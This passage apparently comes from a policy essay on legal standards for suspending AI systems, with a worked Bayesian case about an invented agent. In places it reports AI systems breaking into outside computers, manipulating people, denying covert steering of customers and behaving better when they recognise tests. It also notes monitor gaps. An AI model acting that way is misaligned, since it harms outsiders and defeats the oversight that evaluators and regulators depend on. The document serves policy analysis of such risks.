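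The bill gives companies less protection than the FRONTIER Act does. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no standard of proof, no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. The process is also slow to start, because a company has 15 days to report an incident.

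| | EU interim measures | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill | Bill |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Harm test | Urgent risk of serious damage, plus an apparent breach of the AI Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has occurred |
| Standard of proof | Prima facie finding of the breach | Adequate evidence, at the hearing | None named |
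| Expiry | None stated | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None stated |

If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would block any other federal order based on an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing the order expressly mentioned section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention it. A company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security after a loss of control would argue that the order was really based on such a risk and was therefore blocked.

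### Prospects and arguments

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed Obernolte's bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models. No vote on either bill appears to have been reported by early December. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) had called agreement on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable this year". Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

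Supporters, including Lieu (2026), who makes the case for his bill in *AI is already too powerful*, argue that the government needs the power before a disaster happens. The June episode may persuade companies too, because it showed that the government will halt a model without a dedicated law. The practical choice may therefore be between a power with deadlines and written findings and a power with neither.

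David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has been the most prominent opponent of new federal controls. He told CBS News in September that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposes a system of government approval and prefers to discipline developers through product liability, meaning lawsuits by people their products injure.

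Liability gives a company a reason to halt its own product early, and UPS grounded its MD-11s before the FAA acted. Liability works less well when victims can't trace their injuries to the product or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A lawsuit usually comes after the injury. Sacks's objection is stronger against requiring approval for every model than against an emergency power that officials would rarely use. Europe is combining the two approaches, with stricter product liability rules taking effect on 9 December 2026.

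### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something broader in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow down enough to be safe, but that pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, puts outside evaluators inside the companies, limits how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and paces development at the frontier.

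*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of Axios reporting, describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026).

The wait would apply to every new model, so no official would have to prove danger first, just as with the 30 days a drug company must wait before starting a trial. It would give evaluators time to find problems before any company had built on the model, when a halt is least disruptive. If they found a serious danger, the government would still need a separate power to stop the model, with its own harm test and standard of proof.

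Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an established company would shape the rules to hold back its rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, although according to AIAIAI.FYI, leaders of other large AI companies called for limits at about the same time. The charge is partly convincing for audits and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would delay the company with the most advanced model at least as much as those behind it. A government power to block models would not obviously favor Anthropic either, since Commerce had forced Anthropic's own models off the market five months earlier.

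## Choosing a standard for AI systems

Both House bills will lapse in January, so whoever drafts the next one can reconsider which standard to use. All of the older standards are hard to apply to a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, because it may behave well whenever somebody is checking. The nuclear regulator's approach, which lets officials act on a serious gap in the safety case, is probably the best one to borrow. But the law would have to require developers to write a safety case, and it would have to limit which gaps justify a halt.

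### What evidence of misalignment looks like

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The system did something harmful or forbidden in real use | People often dispute the cause |
| Test results | The system can do something dangerous, or misbehaves in at least one situation | A good result may mean that the model recognised the test |
| Monitoring records | What the system did when nobody was testing it | The developer holds them, and monitors miss things |
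| Studies of the model's internals | Possible signs of what the model is computing, whatever it writes | The methods are immature |

Incidents are the easiest evidence for a judge to understand. Benton (2026) cites two recent examples in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet.

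It is harder to say what such incidents reveal about a system's aims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that hacking by its model Claude was best explained by misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, is also sceptical of the more alarming reading but accepts that these systems "still pose risks".

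An emergency order doesn't have to settle whether a bad goal or a bad setting caused an AI system's harmful behavior. If an agent has broken into a stranger's computer, other people are in danger until somebody fixes the cause, whichever it is. Drafters should therefore base the harm test on what a system does and leave out the word "misaligned." The cause matters more for the remedy, since a company may be able to correct a setting in an afternoon.

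Some incidents are much better evidence of a lasting danger than others. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades incidents on two scales in its June progress report: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was (METR, 2026). An agent that broke out of a restricted environment and hid the fact would score high on both, while one that deleted a file by mistake would score low.

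A clean record is weaker evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded. With a 10 percent chance of disaster at each launch, nine successes in a row would still happen about 39 percent of the time. The record for AI may also be incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well developers' precautions work.

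Tests of what a model can do are becoming less precise. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of that model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a deeper problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish the two. METR worried in March that this had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. Ordinary software can also perform differently in tests and in real use, though the problem is milder. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as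 Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation and far worse in hospitals.

A failed test is therefore much more informative than a pass. Suppose 99 percent of safe models pass a test, and 90 percent of misaligned models also pass because they recognise that they are being tested. A safe model is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass barely changes the odds that a model is safe. But a misaligned model is ten times as likely to fail as a safe one.

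Monitoring records come closest to showing how a system behaves when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated checks on what its models do inside the company. But monitoring can fail unnoticed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers (automated filters).

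Outsiders see these records only if the developer lets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents used internally by the four companies that took part. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026), the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A regulator could keep such information confidential, but it would need a legal right to see it.

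Studying a model's internals could eventually reveal dangers that its good behaviour in tests hides, because researchers examine the calculations behind an answer as well as the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described techniques for explaining a model's outputs as "severely limited". Until researchers agree on how often such methods are wrong, officials should treat a worrying result as grounds to search the monitoring records, but not as the sole basis for a suspension order.

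### METR's October review

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" before. It supported this rating with a chain of claims graded by likelihood, including that its models were "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

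METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

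Suppose a regulator had to decide whether to suspend these models based only on METR's review. The regulator would lose if it had to show that serious harm is likely, because METR thought the risk was low, but the developer would lose if it had to confidently rule out misalignment. Neither side can quickly produce a test that would settle the matter, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion and how much they have to prove.

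An inadequate safety case is not the same as evidence of danger. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

METR's main reason for reassurance may also stop applying soon, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's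 early warning threshold. A regulator that accepts limited ability as a reason to leave a model in use should name the model and reassess the next one.

### Likely harm and missing information

The six standards from the older regimes need different things, and AI has some of them.

| Standard | What AI has | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial likelihood of serious harm (pesticides) | Substitutes, in many cases | Past disasters to count |
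| Insufficient information (drug trials) | Unanswered questions about each new model | A prior licence and an agreed set of tests |
| Reasonable grounds to believe (vaccines) | Real incidents | A short list of intended uses |
| Prior court approval (consumer products) | Services that a company can quickly switch off | Enough evidence outside the developer |
| Adequate evidence of a gap in the safety case (reactors) | Some voluntary safety reports | A general duty to make a safety case |
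| Shared design defect (aircraft) | Identical copies | Behaviour that is the same when tested |

EPA could suspend DCPA because it could compare the dose that harmed rat fetuses with the dose a farmworker might receive. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. If a model deceives its supervisors in one of 50 simulated offices, an official can't use that rate to calculate the probability that the model will cause a disaster before a hearing ends. There are no past AI catastrophes to count either. Casper and colleagues quote two sceptics of such forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

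The pesticide test works better for harms that happen often. If a company's AI agents break into outsiders' computers several times a month, officials can count the break-ins and reasonably predict more. During a halt, many customers could switch to a rival's model, which would make the halt less disruptive. But Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, so the substitute could have the same fault.

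EPA wins close cases because a manufacturer must keep justifying its registration. An AI regulator would also lack this advantage, because developers need no equivalent federal licence to release a model in the United States. Under the general rule, the agency would have to persuade the decision-maker, so it would lose a case that was still evenly balanced after METR's review.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold because it has too little information about a trial's risks. An AI regulator with a similar power would need to define how much information is enough. The FDA can ask for a missing animal study, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI system is aligned, so a hold that required such proof might never end. The regulator could reasonably ask for more specific information, such as access to monitoring records or an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

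A hold does the least harm before anyone depends on the product. With AI, that means before the developer's own staff start using a new model, which may be well before the public does. Anthropic judged in its August report that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment was less likely to come from use outside the company than from use inside it. If so, a hold that applied only to public release would miss the more dangerous stage. Once millions of people rely on a model, missing information is a weaker reason to halt it, unless the regulator has just learned of a gap that changes its assessment of the risk.

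### Reasonable grounds and a judge's approval

Officials could often show "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had done something dangerous. Logs of an agent entering a stranger's server, for example, would provide an objective factual basis. But the ground on which the FDA suspended the vaccine Ixchiq, that it was not safe for all of its intended uses, would be too broad for AI. A vaccine has few intended uses, while people use a general-purpose model for homework, medical notes and thousands of other things, and it will be unsafe for at least one of them. An agency could therefore suspend almost any model it disliked. A drafter who borrows this standard should tie it to a named harm, such as unauthorised attacks on outside computers.

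The vaccine standard also relies on case reports, which mean little without knowing how many people used the product. A developer can probably count conversations more accurately than the FDA could count doses of Ixchiq. But officials would have to get that count from the developer, so if they can suspend a system, they should also be able to demand the count.

Requiring a court's approval first would make it harder for officials to misuse the suspension power, but they would have to gather most of their evidence before they could act. CPSC could get evidence about a heater by plugging it in and watching it burn. The government can test a public AI model too, but it can't examine the developer's logs or unreleased models unless it is given access. It might have to sue to get the records, and then prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence while the system stayed in use.

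A company can usually switch an AI service off and back on quickly, whereas a grower who misses the spraying season can't get it back. This favours suspending AI services first and holding the hearing soon afterwards. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of the government's June order. An order that expires in a few days unless a judge extends it would protect the public quickly and keep the harm from a mistake fairly small, though customers might still lose work that they can't recover.

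### Gaps in the safety case

Some AI developers have begun to write something like a reactor's safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. They published METR's independent review alongside the report. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but most such efforts elsewhere are voluntary.

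The reactor standard suits AI because it doesn't require officials to estimate the probability of a disaster, as the NRC's 1979 earthquake orders showed. An AI regulator could act if it learned that a model had recognised most of the tests in its safety case as tests, or that a crucial monitor had been switched off for a month. Officials could establish either fact with adequate evidence, and a developer could use its own records to respond.

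But taken literally, this standard would allow too many halts. METR's October review might well count as adequate evidence of a serious gap in Anthropic's safety case. A regulator could then have suspended models that the same reviewers thought were probably low-risk. If other developers' safety cases were no better, officials could choose which company to halt.

The law should therefore require officials to identify a specific failure in something the safety case depends on, and to explain how it could lead to severe harm that nothing else in the case would prevent. On METR's account, officials probably could not have met this standard for Anthropic's July models, because the models' limited abilities kept the risk low. They might be able to meet it for a more capable model with the same weak monitoring.

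A frank safety case also gives the regulator evidence for a suspension order. For example, Anthropic published a list of its own report's limitations, which a government lawyer could quote. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing because opposing lawyers may use the documents. If candid reports led to suspensions and vague ones didn't, developers would write vague ones. The law should therefore require a safety case from every developer of a frontier model and treat a missing or evasive one as a serious gap in itself.

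### One model, many copies

When a bracket breaks on an aircraft, the FAA has to determine whether the cause was the aircraft's design or one bad repair. Copies of an AI model contain the same weights, so one confirmed failure can be strong evidence about all of them. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

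Identical copies of a model don't always behave alike, because a model's conduct also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic's August report has a separate category for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. An official who wants to halt every copy should show that the failure came from the model and not from one customer's settings. The obvious way to do this is to recreate the incident with different settings. If the model misbehaves again, that is good evidence of a shared fault, but good behaviour would not rule one out, because the model may have detected the test.

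An order covering every copy of a model could shut down a hospital's software along with a shopping assistant. If the danger comes from agents that act without human approval, the regulator could halt those agents and still let people ask the model questions. The regulator would also need a different test for lifting the order from the one used for aircraft. Owners could return an MD-11 to service by replacing a part, but a developer that retrains a model may have taught it only to behave better in tests. The regulator should ask for evidence from monitored real use, starting with a small group of users. If anyone can download a model's weights, even a well-founded order has limited effect, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies.

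### Who should bear the burden

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms.

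Those who would put the burden of proof on developers argue that a regulator can lift a mistaken halt but can't reverse a catastrophe. They also say that developers control much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

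Casper and colleagues' argument supports a duty to produce evidence more strongly than it supports easy suspensions. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. A suspension is clearly substantive, while process rules include registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess the risks. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

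Some proposals would go further and require permission in advance. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like safety review before wide release. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency that could license the most capable models and revoke their licences. Later that month, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most advanced projects. Licensing would give the regulator the advantage EPA has in close cases. It would also delay useful systems and could favour companies that can afford the process.

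Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that treating AI like an older kind of technology is an "analogy trap" that produces overlapping and often contradictory rules. This is a good reason not to copy a whole regulatory regime. Drug regulation, for example, relies on trials that test a medicine for a particular condition, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to a particular use. The objection is weaker against borrowing a single rule, such as how strong the evidence must be before an official can act.

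Others want better evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the article's authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. Those affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument. A mistaken halt can disrupt millions of people's work, and officials can use a loosely worded power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. But a suspension that expires within weeks is less committal than a permanent ban, so it should need less evidence.

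The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand AI's "marginal risks" compared with existing computer systems before they depart from existing rules. The expected-cost rule is similar in that it counts only the harm a halt would prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that society needs a broad set of defences, and that resilience, the most neglected of these, must become central. If criminals can easily switch to another model, suspending one may achieve less than repairing the software they attack. This argument is weaker when the danger comes from a particular model's own conduct, because switching off that model stops the conduct even if its rivals are just as capable.

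A standard that requires demonstrated harm is risky because the first harm could be the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. It would be more reasonable to require proof of a warning sign, such as a serious incident or the failure of an important safeguard. Waiting for evidence also takes time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's earlier proposal to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules once those laws produced evidence. By Amodei's own estimate, powerful AI was then only one or two years away, which left little time for two rounds of legislation.

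A standard can be too high as well as too low. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block an AI system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

The burden of proof should depend on whether people already rely on the system. Before a developer puts a frontier model into use, even internally, it should have to persuade the regulator that its safety case is adequate. Once the model is in use, the government should have to produce adequate evidence of a serious incident or a specific failure in the safety case. Because the developer holds most of the relevant records, it should then have to show why use can safely continue. A developer might rush a model into use to escape the earlier burden, so use without an accepted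 safety case should by itself be a ground for suspension.

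## A worked case: suspending a widely used AI system

Courier is an invented AI agent that reads email, makes payments and edits files for millions of people. A government test has just flagged it as dangerous, and an official must decide whether to suspend it. With the numbers assumed below, a flagged system has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. That can justify a 30-day halt, but it is far below the preponderance of the evidence standard.

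### What the warning means

Every number about Courier is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A system counts as dangerous if it will cause a severe loss unless somebody stops and fixes it.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparable systems that are dangerous | 1 in 200 |
| Dangerous systems that the test flags | 80% |
| Safe systems that the test flags | 4% |
| Cost of a 30-day halt | $6 billion |
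| Loss from a missed danger | $600 billion in one version, $60 billion in the other |
| Time needed to find and fix the danger | 30 days |

If one of 200 comparable systems is dangerous and the test has an 80 percent chance of flagging it, the expected number of true alarms is 0.8. The test also flags 4 percent of the 199 safe systems, or about 8. Of the roughly 8.8 alarms in total, about 9 percent are true.

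Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

(0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.995) = 0.0040 / 0.0438 ≈ 9.1%.

The test wrongly flags only 4 percent of safe systems, but safe systems are so much more common than dangerous ones that it produces ten false alarms for every true one. An official who hears only the 4 percent figure might conclude that Courier is 96 percent likely to be dangerous, confusing the share of safe systems that fail with the share of failing systems that are safe.

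The first assumption is the weakest, because nobody knows how many AI systems are dangerous. If one in 1,000 were, a flagged system would have a 2 percent chance of being dangerous; if one in 50 were, the chance would be 29 percent. One flag would satisfy the preponderance standard only if more than one in 21 comparable systems were dangerous.

The test's assumed accuracy is within the range that researchers have measured. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes to detect lies. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One of the test models secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied it when asked. A probe caught 94 percent of those denials with 2 percent false alarms. When the same model believed it was talking to a free user, the probe caught 2 percent. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested simpler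 probes on records of AI agents that had falsified something.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's test (assumed) | 80% | 4% | 9% |
| *Telling FIBS*, business customers | 94% | 2% | 19% |
| *Telling FIBS*, free users | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| *AgentDecept* | 57% | 2% | 12% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter setting | 19% | 1% | 9% |

The last column applies the assumed share of one in 200. It is only a rough guide because these detectors assessed single conversations or tasks, while the official has to judge a whole system. The third row is worrying because it shows that a detector can be excellent in one setting and worthless in another, and the official may not know which setting the test resembled.

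### Whether the halt is worth its cost

Under the expected-cost rule, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the loss it would prevent. Halting Courier would cost $6 billion, so if a missed danger would cost $600 billion, the threshold is 1 percent. The probability that Courier is dangerous is well above that, and leaving it in use would cost about $55 billion on average.

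If a missed danger would cost $60 billion, the threshold is 10 percent and the case for halting Courier falls just short. Leaving it in use would cost about $5.5 billion on average, slightly less than halting it.

The halt breaks even at a loss of about $66 billion, so the official only has to decide whether the loss would be more or less than that.

Under a preponderance standard, an official could not suspend the system in either version, because the standard requires a probability above 50 percent, however large the possible loss, and the probability here is 9 percent. In the first version, the official would have to accept an average loss of $55 billion to save $6 billion.

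### A second test

If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags Courier, the probability of danger rises to about 67 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard.

Independence here means that, among safe systems, those that fail the first test are no more likely than the others to fail the second, and that the same is true among dangerous systems. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence a "strong assumption".

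It is seldom safe to assume that two tests of a single AI model are independent. The crudest mistake is to repeat the same test and count the result as independent evidence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities repeatedly. The errors in two answers from one model were so strongly correlated (0.906) that 30 answers provided about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

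Using different tests helps less if AI models grade the results, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' labels gave about as much information as those of two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate.

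The average correlation between two of Kohli's judges was 0.39. Applying that figure to Courier's two tests gives only a rough estimate, since grading sentences is a different task, but it shows how much correlation between the tests could matter. The table shows the number of alarms among 20,000 comparable systems, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Evidence | Dangerous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Chance of danger |
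|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 796 | 9% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 32 | 67% |
| Two tests with errors correlated at 0.39 | 70 | 331 | 18% |
| The same test twice, with identical errors | 80 | 796 | 9% |

Two tests can also share errors because of the model being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could all tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. A dangerous model that recognises tests could therefore pass both. Li and colleagues also point out that a model may behave badly when it recognises that a simulation has no consequences, so a safe model could fail both.

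How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot tasks, and one model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's awareness of testing increased its covert behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding such awareness to a model's written reasoning, or removing it, barely changed the model's answers.

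Even if Courier failed both tests only because it took them for simulations, as its developer may argue, it could still do harm by mistaking a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

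The official should look for a second source of evidence whose errors would have different causes, such as records of what Courier did for real customers, read by people who had no part in the first test. Agreement between similar detectors is poor reassurance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when detectors share a consistent error, no disagreement between them reveals it.

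### One file, four legal tests

If the official has only the first flag, the result depends heavily on which test the law uses and how a judge interprets it.

| Legal test | Result on one flag | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Probably met, if the belief is that Courier poses a serious risk | Whether the official must believe that Courier is dangerous or only that it may be |
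| Adequate evidence | Probably met, if the law asks for a gap in the safety case | Whether a test with ten false alarms for each true one is "reliable" |
| Substantial likelihood of serious harm | Arguable at $600 billion, doubtful at $60 billion | Whether 9 percent is "substantial", and whether the answer depends on the size of the loss |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Not met, if the government must prove that Courier is dangerous | Whether proving a 9 percent risk would be enough |

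A failed test gives the official an objective factual basis, which helps meet the "reasonable grounds" standard. But the chance that Courier is dangerous is only one in eleven, whereas in *Pringle* the chance that the drugs belonged to any one passenger may have been one in three. A developer could fairly argue that nobody has reasonable grounds to believe something that is ten times more likely to be false than true.

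The adequate-evidence test avoids this difficulty if the law is about safety cases. Suppose the developer claims in its safety case that Courier never hides a payment from its user. The test in which Courier hid one is then direct evidence against that claim, and nobody has to calculate the probability of a disaster.

The official and the developer could each reasonably defend their reading of the pesticide test. The official would cite *Ethyl*, where the court accepted a lower probability for a graver harm. The developer would reply that "likelihood" must mean more than one chance in eleven.

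Under the preponderance standard, the government can win or lose on the same evidence, depending on what the law requires it to prove. It loses if it must prove that Courier is dangerous. If it must prove only that Courier has at least a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, it wins, provided it can prove the assumptions behind the 9 percent figure.

Once a second test flags the system, the question is whether the tests are independent. If the judge assumes they are, the chance of danger is 67 percent, which is high enough to uphold even a lasting ban. If the judge instead accepts a correlation of 0.39, the chance falls to 18 percent, which is too low for a lasting ban. The government's expert should therefore have to explain how much the tests' errors overlap.

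### A three-stage draft rule

The draft below sets a low standard of proof for a short suspension and requires more evidence for a longer one. "The risk test" is met when continued use carries a risk of severe harm that outweighs the harm of the suspension.

| | Provisional order | Extension | Lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Reasonable grounds to believe that the system meets the risk test | Adequate evidence that it meets the risk test, from at least two sources, with an account of how far their errors overlap | More likely than not, the system is dangerous and no narrower restriction would be enough |
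| Who decides | The agency | A judge, after hearing both sides | A judge, after a full hearing |
| Who carries the burden | The agency, which must file its evidence with the order | The agency must produce its evidence first, and the developer must then show why use can safely continue | The agency, throughout |
| Expiry | Day 10, with no renewal | Day 30, renewable in steps of up to 30 days until day 90 | None, but the agency must review it every year |
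| What the developer can show to end it | The test was faulty, or a narrower restriction would work | The system no longer meets the risk test | A repaired system does not meet the risk test |

The decision at the first two stages depends on risk, so a 9 percent chance of a very large loss can justify a halt. The extension is harder to get than the provisional order because it requires a second source and the judge also weighs the developer's evidence. The nuclear regulator's presiding officer, by contrast, draws every inference in the staff's favour.

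The last stage asks whether the system is actually dangerous, and the expected-cost rule supports that change. If a ban costs $6 billion a month, one that lasts 50 months costs $300 billion. That is half of a $600 billion loss, so the threshold reaches 50 percent. For a $60 billion loss, it gets there in five months. (Customers will move to other systems, which should reduce the monthly cost and make these periods longer.)

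Suppose a missed danger in Courier's case would cost $600 billion. On day 0, the agency issues a provisional order after the first flag. By day 10, a second team has tested Courier with human graders and flagged it too. The judge accepts that the tests overlap, puts the chance of danger at 18 percent and extends the order.

Investigators then search the records of Courier's real-world use. Assume that such a search finds apparent proof of danger in 90 percent of dangerous systems and 1 percent of safe ones, and that its errors are independent of the tests' errors. If investigators find such proof, the probability that Courier is dangerous rises to about 95 percent, and the agency can win a lasting ban. If they find none, the probability falls to about 2 percent, and Courier returns to use by day 90.

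Two percent is still above the 1 percent threshold for a 30-day halt. But another month would prevent the loss only if investigators had another way to find the fault. Otherwise, it would only delay the loss. The better course is to let Courier resume with close monitoring.

In the $60 billion version, the agency would leave Courier in use after the first flag and order the second test immediately. At 18 percent, a 30-day halt would then be worthwhile.

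### Repeated false alarms

If the agency tested 200 systems like Courier and halted every one it flagged, it would halt about nine, at a total cost of $53 billion. The halts would prevent an average of $480 billion in losses in the first version and $48 billion in the second. Even in the first version, where the policy is clearly worthwhile, ten of every eleven suspended developers would have done nothing wrong, and the public might start to ignore the warnings.

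Repeatedly testing the same system makes this problem worse. If monthly results were independent, a safe system tested every month would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the results were correlated, the same safe system might fail every time. The draft should therefore bar a second provisional order based on the same kind of test unless the agency has materially different facts.

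The agency should also publish what it eventually finds about each flagged system. If each flagged system had a 9 percent chance of being dangerous, the probability of 50 in a row turning out to be safe would be below 1 percent. Officials who saw such a run would have good reason to lower their estimate of how many systems are dangerous.

### Evidence that the developer holds

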